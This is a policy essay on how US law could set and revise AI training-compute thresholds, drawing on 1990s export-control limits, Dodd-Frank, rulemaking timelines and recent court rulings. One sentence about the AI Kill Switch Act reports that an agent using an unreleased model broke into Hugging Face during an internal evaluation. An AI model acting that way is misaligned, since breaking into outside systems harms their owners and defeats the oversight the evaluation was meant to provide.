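Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports a separate forecast with similar results. It expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch concludes that regulators would have to raise a fixed threshold or handle a large number of models. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so a law that counted every substantial modification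 would cover more models.

The public evidence from 2026 isn't good enough to test these forecasts. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 it can't rule out, but the latest entries date from mid-2025. At that point the list agreed well with Kumar and Manning, whose median count rose from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. But Epoch's estimates put only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP, while the median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24.

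Some of that difference must come from secrecy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, which outsiders need to estimate compute. But growth may also have slowed. The report also found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks GPT-5 used less, so GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, may have been below the American line when OpenAI released it.

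If 81 models do cross 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and all of them could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator concerned about that ability would need more staff rather than a higher threshold.

### How long a relative line holds on to a new ability

A relative threshold covers a dangerous ability when it first appears, but later the ability can be reached with less compute than the threshold. Suppose the ability first appears in the largest run to date, which uses R compute, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. The threshold rises fivefold a year, so after t years it is 5^t × R/10. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for the ability falls to R/g^t. These are equal when (5g)^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln(5g).

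If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a developer just below the line could reproduce the ability after about seven months. With threefold improvement it would take ten months, and with sixtyfold less than five. This delay is close to the lag that Epoch measured in cyber abilities, so a relative threshold might stop covering an ability at about the time the public could download it anyway. That is acceptable if the country has prepared by then.

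Regulators could gain more time by widening the band. A line at about a thirtieth of the largest run would keep covering the ability for a little over ten months at tenfold improvement. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would cover about 23 new models a year instead of 15. Eight extra models a year seems a small burden for more than three extra months of coverage.

The relative threshold also has practical problems. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could look at the largest existing model every three months and cover any model in the next quarter that was at least a tenth as large. But companies often keep the size of their largest run secret, so a startup couldn't work out its legal duties on its own. The regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold each quarter.

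The largest run may not produce the most capable model. Transformer reported that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If one company trained an inefficient model ten times the size of anyone else's, the line would rise to the level of its rivals' best models and might exempt them. Basing the line on the median of the five largest runs by different developers would prevent this.

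### Regulating large developers

Some critics would stop using model size to decide who falls under the law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. There is a precedent in American law, which often regulates banks and insurers according to firm size.

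Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will become a worse guide to danger and harder to define. If a training run fails halfway and restarts, it is unclear whether the wasted operations count. Models may someday keep learning while people use them. A developer might use a covered model to discover a much better design and then train a small model with that design, and regulators would have to decide whether to cover the small model too. States could answer such questions differently, so the same model would need a safety plan in one state and nothing in another.

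Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A lab may guard an algorithmic secret badly, or hire someone who sabotages its systems. A hundred small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one. Company-wide rules can cover these problems, and that seems true whichever trigger a law uses. They accept that a statute could combine the two approaches by applying company-wide duties to any developer that has trained one model with 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act is a version of this, since its upper tiers add revenue and spending tests to the compute line.

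The proposal is meant for people who want to watch the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this fairly directly. They expect the largest developers to bring the newest risks and want the public to learn about those risks early.

### Revising a money test

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need changes much less often than a compute line. They are probably right, though the difference is smaller than it looks. Epoch estimated that hardware spending on the largest training run grew about threefold a year. Over three years, that is a 27-fold increase, compared with 125-fold for compute. If spending triples each year, a company that spends $100 million this year will pass $1 billion in just over two years. If Congress wants to cover only the leaders, it will have to raise the dollar figure every few years, by far more than inflation.

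Accounting rules would also need attention, because a company might divide its research budget among subsidiaries to keep each one under the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending to prevent such splitting, and uses a 36-month total, which makes it harder to shift costs between years.

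The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, sets its threshold in dollars rather than compute. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026 to make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

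The cost test works as a compute threshold that rises as chips get cheaper, without anyone having to propose a rule or defend an increase. In 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price. If chips deliver twice as much for the money every two years, the same sum buys about 2.8 × 10^26 in 2026 and twice that in 2028. This is roughly what a regulator wants for following the most advanced models, though the threshold rises more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. A cost test is worse than a fixed compute threshold at holding to one level of capability. It goes out of date even faster, because cheaper chips and better methods both reduce the cost of reaching that level.

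The revenue test has a more immediate flaw. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it could be exempt for its first year on the market unless the bill treats it as a continuation of an older system. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent using an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that operators offer to third parties, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

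### Developers who spend little

Every trigger based on money misses people who reach a dangerous ability cheaply. In the three-year example above, the developer who spends $120,000 would be far below any spending test in Congress. That developer might well build on other people's work. Ball described how Cohere, a company that sells AI to businesses, released an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 within about a year, with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, merged existing open models into one that scored better than the originals, without training anything from scratch. Merging takes very little compute, so it would avoid a compute line too.

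Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that highly dangerous abilities might spread so far that models well behind the frontier could help many people build weapons, and that they have no "very good answer" for regulating those models. If only a manageable number of smaller firms worked on the risky systems, Congress could write separate rules for them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this situation would last. Strict controls on using or possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but they fear the controls would threaten personal liberty and doubt that one country could make them work alone. They mainly recommend spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, probably with the help of the strongest models.

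It's an honest answer, but it makes the whole proposal depend on the time to prepare. For software, where defenders can patch what a strong model finds, that may be enough. For pathogens, a country that hasn't arranged screening and laboratory controls before the ability spreads will have few other defenses.

### The reply from the defenders of compute

Governor Newsom and others had earlier raised similar criticisms, asking why the law should count operations instead of measuring actual risks. Transformer replied that measuring the risks of every new model would require thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that obviously pose no danger. Large companies could afford these evaluations, but startups couldn't. Using a compute threshold as a first filter lets startups skip them.

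Transformer also considered three substitutes (the number of users, a model's demonstrated impact and the money spent on it) and judged that all three track performance less closely than training compute does. Many such measures also become available only after release, when it may be too late. That objection is serious for the Kill Switch Act's revenue test but has little force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts planned spending, so a company knows in January whether the law will apply to it that year.

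The defenders of compute thresholds have no better answer to low-cost followers than the people they criticise. Transformer recommends a line that "slowly rises over time" so that only a handful of companies have to comply, but that line would exempt the $120,000 developer just as a billion-dollar spending test would. The closest the article comes to a solution is a clause from versions of SB 1047 that would also cover models with abilities similar to those of models at the compute line. Transformer calls this a fudge, but it is the only one of these tests that could apply to a merged or distilled model from a small team. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result triggers the law, developers will avoid looking for one, so the agency would have to test small open models itself.

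Transformer's rule usefully lets the regulator raise the line only after testing the current generation of models and finding nothing dangerous. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the reason for raising the line no longer holds for that ability. A statute could then give that ability its own line, which falls as methods improve, while the general line keeps following the largest runs. President Biden's executive order already had two lines, a general one at 10^26 FLOP and a lower one at 10^23 for models trained on DNA or RNA data. Drafters who copied it would need better evidence for the lower number, since a biological model the size of AlphaFold would have been a thousand times too small to count.

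## Whether a regulator can move the line in time and within the law

The power to revise a compute threshold is of little use if the official who holds it acts too late or a court strikes down the new number. No government appears to have changed a training-compute threshold already in force, so evidence on timing has to come from other numbers that officials had to keep current. The closest match is an old US limit on the speed of exported computers, which presidents revised seven times between 1993 and January 2002 because computers kept getting faster.

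### The limit on exported computers

In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because buyers might use them to design weapons or break codes. The Commerce Department measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls*, a higher figure meant more raw performance in principle but didn't show how well a machine would run a particular program. Governments have used both MTOPS, which is a rate, and training compute, which is a total, as rough tests of who needs permission.

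In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, whose limits appear in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Sales to tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Sales to tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

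Those limits did not change for three and a half years. In the 30 months from July 1999, presidents raised them five times. The first increase doubled the tier 2 limit to 20,000 MTOPS and also raised the tier 3 limit, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The table shows the starting point and the four increases that followed.

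| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The tier 3 export limit rose 27-fold in six years, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Had it stayed at its 1996 level, a company would have needed a licence in 2004 to sell many new desktop computers to a school in Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktops that year at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

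The last increase was also quick, taking effect on 3 March 2002, 60 days after President Bush announced it. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2002), Commerce skipped notice and comment because section 553 exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. A law that licenses training runs inside the United States would be hard to fit into that exemption, so an AI regulator shouldn't expect to move a line that quickly.

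### What Congress asked for and what it got

Congress worried that presidents were raising the limit without looking hard at the risks. In November 1997 it passed section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. The president could raise that notification level, but only after sending Congress a report on how far other countries could already supply computers between the old and new levels, every military use for such computers, and how those uses would affect national security.

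The new level then took effect only after a waiting period, which the amended law, in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, sets at 60 days. The period was evidently longer at first. The higher notification level that President Clinton announced in August 2000 didn't take effect until February 2001, and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) attributes the delay to the waiting period.

GAO repeatedly found fault with the president's reports. The best documented case is the report of December 2001, which justified the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to the new limit, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that by May only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later,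 and some had no plans to make one.

Both the prediction and the request for a higher limit came from industry. A coalition of computer companies, co-chaired by the head of government affairs at Unisys, made the request in a letter. Commerce could have run its own study of foreign supply, but officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department didn't have the resources for such studies.

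The report barely covered military uses. Defense Department figures showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's own computing needs, which suggests they could be very useful to a foreign army too. Officials admitted that they had based the number on the market and the limits of what they could control. There was also little trade to protect. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

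The State Department accepted some of this criticism but thought the decision was right, because foreign buyers could link small, uncontrolled machines into a powerful cluster. GAO itself had reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, when the limit was 28,000. But a Defense Department study of October 2001 concluded that clusters didn't match a single large machine. The president's report also hadn't relied on the clustering argument. The new limit may have been sound even though the reasons given for it were poor.

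An AI regulator could easily repeat this pattern. The companies that want a higher line know the most about their models, and an agency without staff or money will tend to rely on the companies' numbers. Every increase in the table released sellers from a duty, so the export controls offer no evidence of how a regulator would fare if it had to lower a compute line against the interests of the companies that hold the data.

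The changes of 2000 and 2002 help show how long Congress should make an agency wait before a new threshold takes effect. GAO published its criticism of the August 2000 change on 18 December, about two months before the notification level rose, so Congress still had time to step in. By 2002 the wait was 60 days, and GAO's report came out five months after the increase had taken effect. If Congress wants an independent audit of a new compute threshold before it takes effect, it has to allow about six months. When the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in that time.

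### The measure that Congress had written into law

The president could change the MTOPS threshold but could not replace MTOPS as the measure. By December 2000, government and industry experts agreed that the measure was out of date, because it handled new processor designs badly and ignored clusters. A Commerce advisory committee had looked at three alternatives, but none solved the cluster problem. When GAO criticised Commerce for continuing to use MTOPS, the department replied that the 1997 law required it.

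The requirement also limited what the government could do abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, discussed a European proposal to drop the MTOPS limit, and the American delegation refused partly because of the statute. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. Commerce did not adopt a new formula until 2006, more than five years after GAO reported the experts' conclusion. The formula, published in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, measures performance in trillions of operations per second, weighted by type of processor.

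Training compute could also become a poor measure of a model's ability if developers come to get most of that ability from computation at the time of use. An official who may change only the number of training operations could not fix this. The Center for AI Policy's clause on "technical thresholds" might not cover a new unit. A drafter could add a sentence that lets the agency replace the measure by the same procedure, with a longer comment period because the change is larger.

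### Fifty billion dollars

Congress wrote a fixed threshold into the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which put stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for some of those rules, on the advice of a council of regulators, but not for the core requirements on capital and liquidity.

Many people soon thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on bank supervision, suggested $100 billion in 2014. Congress raised the figure to $250 billion in May 2018. Banks below $100 billion left the regime at once, and most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion left 18 months later unless the Fed decided otherwise. The correction took almost eight years, even though a well-organised industry was asking for it.

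Bank assets grow by a few per cent a year, so eight years of delay did limited damage. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, a threshold that Congress left unchanged for eight years would end up more than 5,000 times too high.

The later record of this discretion is less favorable. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. That was below the new line, but Congress had let the Fed apply the stricter rules to banks of that size, and the Fed had made only partial use of that power. The Fed's own review blamed the bank's managers and, in part, looser rules and less assertive supervision. It isn't clear that the old rules would have saved the bank.

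### The order that told Commerce to keep its number current

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order required developers to report large models and large computing clusters to the government, but not to obtain licences. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The figures in the order, including the general threshold of 10^26 operations, were to apply until Commerce set its own.

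Commerce began collecting information under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, and the White House announced in January 2024 that leading developers had to share their safety test results. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish a proposed rule until 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models and would have required quarterly reports. Its main change was to raise the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Comments closed on 11 October.

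President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. In almost 15 months, the update power had led to one proposal but no change to the 10^26 threshold.

The same bureau did finish the AI Diffusion Rule that month by issuing it as an interim final rule, a shortcut that was available for export controls but not for the domestic reporting rule. The order's short life also shows the weakness of putting an update power in an executive order, since the next president can revoke both the power and the threshold with a signature, while repealing a statute would at least require a vote.

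### How long an ordinary rule takes

A rule that changes one number could be finished fairly quickly, with a realistic minimum of 16 months if nobody sues. That allows three months to gather evidence and draft, three for review by the White House budget office, two for public comments, three to answer them, three for a second White House review, and two before a major rule takes effect. Actual rules often take much longer. In 2009 GAO traced 16 rules at several agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. That is a small sample, and some of those rules were far more complicated than a new compute threshold.

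The table shows how far the compute needed for a given ability would fall while the agency worked, assuming the rates of decline a cautious regulator would plan for.

| Time to change the line | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (the 2002 export increase) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 16 months (a quick rule) | 4.3 times | 22 times | 54 times |
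| 4 years (GAO's average) | 81 times | 10,000 times | 160,000 times |

If the agency picks a number that fits the evidence on the day it starts drafting, then at the tenfold rate the line is already 22 times too high when a quick rule takes effect. If the next rule takes effect two years later, the line is more than 2,000 times too high by then. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay after each final rule would add another factor of three, if its official could lower the line at all.

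The agency knows roughly when the rule will take effect, so it can avoid much of this error by forecasting the right threshold for that date and explaining the forecast. One rule could also set a series of thresholds for the next three years, so the agency would not have to repeat the slow procedure before each change. If algorithms improved more slowly than forecast, a second rule could cancel the later changes.

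If algorithms improve suddenly, section 553 lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", which means that those steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Courts read this exception narrowly. A general forecast about algorithms probably wouldn't satisfy them, especially if the agency had watched the trend for years without acting. A test showing that a particular model below the threshold can help a novice with a pathogen would be much stronger evidence.

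Lawsuits add to the delay, but they also push agencies to use better evidence. A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important factor or can't explain how it got from the data to the number. GAO's criticism of the 2001 report had no legal force, and the new limit on computers took effect anyway. If an AI agency based a notice-and-comment rule on evidence that weak, a court might set the rule aside, which would normally restore the old threshold.

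### How much Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to leave decisions to officials as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning enough guidance that officials can follow it and courts can check whether they did. The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935.

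Opponents of broad delegation hoped to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Telecoms companies pay into it at a rate the Federal Communications Commission approves. The challengers argued that Congress had to limit the amount with a number. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan's opinion upheld the statute because it made clear the general policy and the limits of the Commission's power. The statute calls for "sufficient" funding, and she read that word as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, since money beyond what is needed is more than sufficient.

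That reading should help both regulators and developers in disputes over compute thresholds. The Center's 2025 clause probably gives enough guidance, because its purpose is to keep definitions adequate and it mentions algorithmic efficiency. If a court read "adequate" as the justices read "sufficient", developers could also argue that a threshold far below what safety requires exceeds the regulator's power.

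A harder question is whether a regulator may move the threshold when doing so changes what counts as a crime. The Center's 2024 bill would have made it a felony to train a model after being refused a permit, so lowering the threshold would have exposed more people to prosecution. The nearest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug, without the usual lengthy procedure, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when it delegates the power to make criminal rules, because the drug law was specific enough to meet even a stricter standard.

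The drug law's procedure for emergency bans would be a good model for emergency changes to a compute line. The official must publish a notice, wait 30 days, and consider listed factors such as the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. The ban lapses after a fixed period unless the slower procedure confirms it. An AI statute could let the Administrator lower the line in the same way, on evidence of a named capability, for perhaps two years.

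### How a court would read the clause

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Supreme Court added that Congress can still give an agency discretion. When it does, judges check that the agency stayed within the power it was given and reasoned properly.

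An express clause on changing thresholds is therefore much safer than a general power to make rules, but its scope can still be disputed. For example, a developer might dispute whether the Center's clause covers the definition of "frontier AI model" or the bill's $1 billion spending exemption. Before 2024, the Administrator's own view might have settled both questions. Now a developer can ask a judge to decide them afresh, and the Administrator may learn only after two years of litigation that the power never covered the number that needed changing.

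How far a regulator can move a threshold also depends on the verb in the statute. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Federal Communications Commission "modify" the requirement that phone companies file their rates. The Commission had used this power to excuse every long-distance company except the dominant one. The Court held that to modify means to change moderately, so the Commission had exceeded its authority. In 2023 it similarly ruled that the Education Secretary's authority to "waive or modify" student aid rules didn't allow him to cancel about $430 billion in loans.

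The Center's clause uses the words "update or modify" and sets no cap on the size of a change, but those two cases suggest that a court might impose one. A court-imposed limit would probably stop an Administrator from cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^22 in one rule. It could also block a cut to 10^25, because a judge may not regard a tenfold reduction as moderate, even though tenfold changes are routine in this field. An express tenfold cap would settle the question as well as guard against overreach.

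Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing electricity producers away from coal under a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act. A statute that explicitly lets a regulator change the threshold would largely meet the requirement for clear authorisation. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would raise the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77, which is a small change for the economy as a whole.

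The doctrine poses a greater legal risk the further the agency lowers the line to keep up with the technology. At the tenfold rate, a line that began at 10^26 would fall to 10^23 in three years, and a university department could then exceed it. A developer would argue that Congress had meant to license a few giant companies and the agency was now licensing much of the software industry. Even if the Administrator had followed the clause exactly, a court might find that Congress never clearly agreed to the result. Drafters can reduce this risk by saying in the statute that they expect the line to fall by several factors of ten, and by naming a floor below which lowering it would require a new law.

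### Why one chamber can't veto a new line

Lawmakers who hand over a power often want a quick way to stop its use. American statutes used to provide one through the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress, or even a committee, cancel an official's decision. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Attorney General had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to deport him. The Court held that a vote that changes people's legal rights is lawmaking, so it has to pass both houses and go to the president.

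Congress therefore can't copy the EU's arrangement, in which either Parliament or the Council, acting alone, can block a new line set by the Commission. It can pass a joint resolution against a rule, or require its own approval before a new line takes effect, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. It can also make the agency report a new line and wait before it takes effect, as the 1997 law on computers did. *Chadha* allowed such waiting periods because Congress can use the time to pass an ordinary law.

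A one-house veto meant to limit the Administrator could instead leave the Administrator with more power than Congress intended. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the veto but left the Attorney General's power in place, and a court could do the same with a compute clause. If lawmakers insist on a veto, the bill should say that the power to revise the threshold ends when a court strikes the veto down.

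### An Administrator the president can dismiss

Several safety plans, including ControlAI's, assume a regulator who can resist political pressure. Most American agencies can no longer have the traditional protection from that pressure, which allowed a president to dismiss an agency's head only for misconduct or neglect.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. It overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Commission in March 2025 without claiming that she had done anything wrong, although the statute required a cause. Writing binding rules, enforcing them against companies and deciding cases inside the agency all count as executive power. An Administrator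 who moves a compute line by rule and judges permit applications would do at least two of these.

The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection in a separate case decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court relied on the Fed's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI agency couldn't claim. Whether Congress can protect lower officials appointed by a department head remains unsettled. Congress might try to protect a chief scientist who certifies efficiency measurements, but the courts could strike that protection down.

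Dismissing the Administrator doesn't change the compute line, so a president who wants to raise it still needs a successor to go through notice and comment and defend the result. But a president who wants lighter regulation can usually get it by appointing someone who leaves the line unchanged, because a fixed line becomes looser as methods improve. The ruling makes this easier, since a president no longer has to wait for a stubborn Administrator's term to end.

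Congress still controls a commission's procedures, and the Congressional Research Service lists options such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. These would work badly here, because making action harder protects the public only when leaving the threshold unchanged is safe. If changing the threshold took four votes out of five, a president could keep the old one by dismissing the members who favoured a change.

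A statutory duty to review the threshold every year against listed evidence and publish a decision is more robust, because it binds whoever holds the office and a court can enforce it after a dismissal. A formula that an official only has to calculate is more robust still, because it leaves no judgement for the president to influence. Both have to be in the statute from the start. Justice Gorsuch warned in his concurring opinion that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from an agency, since presidents seldom sign bills that reduce their own authority.

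The Senate also still has the power to confirm officials, but the FRONTIER Act's July text doesn't use it. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The Under Secretary would decide which developers the law covers, and a confirmation hearing would be senators' only chance to ask, before the appointment, what evidence would lead the nominee to change the threshold.
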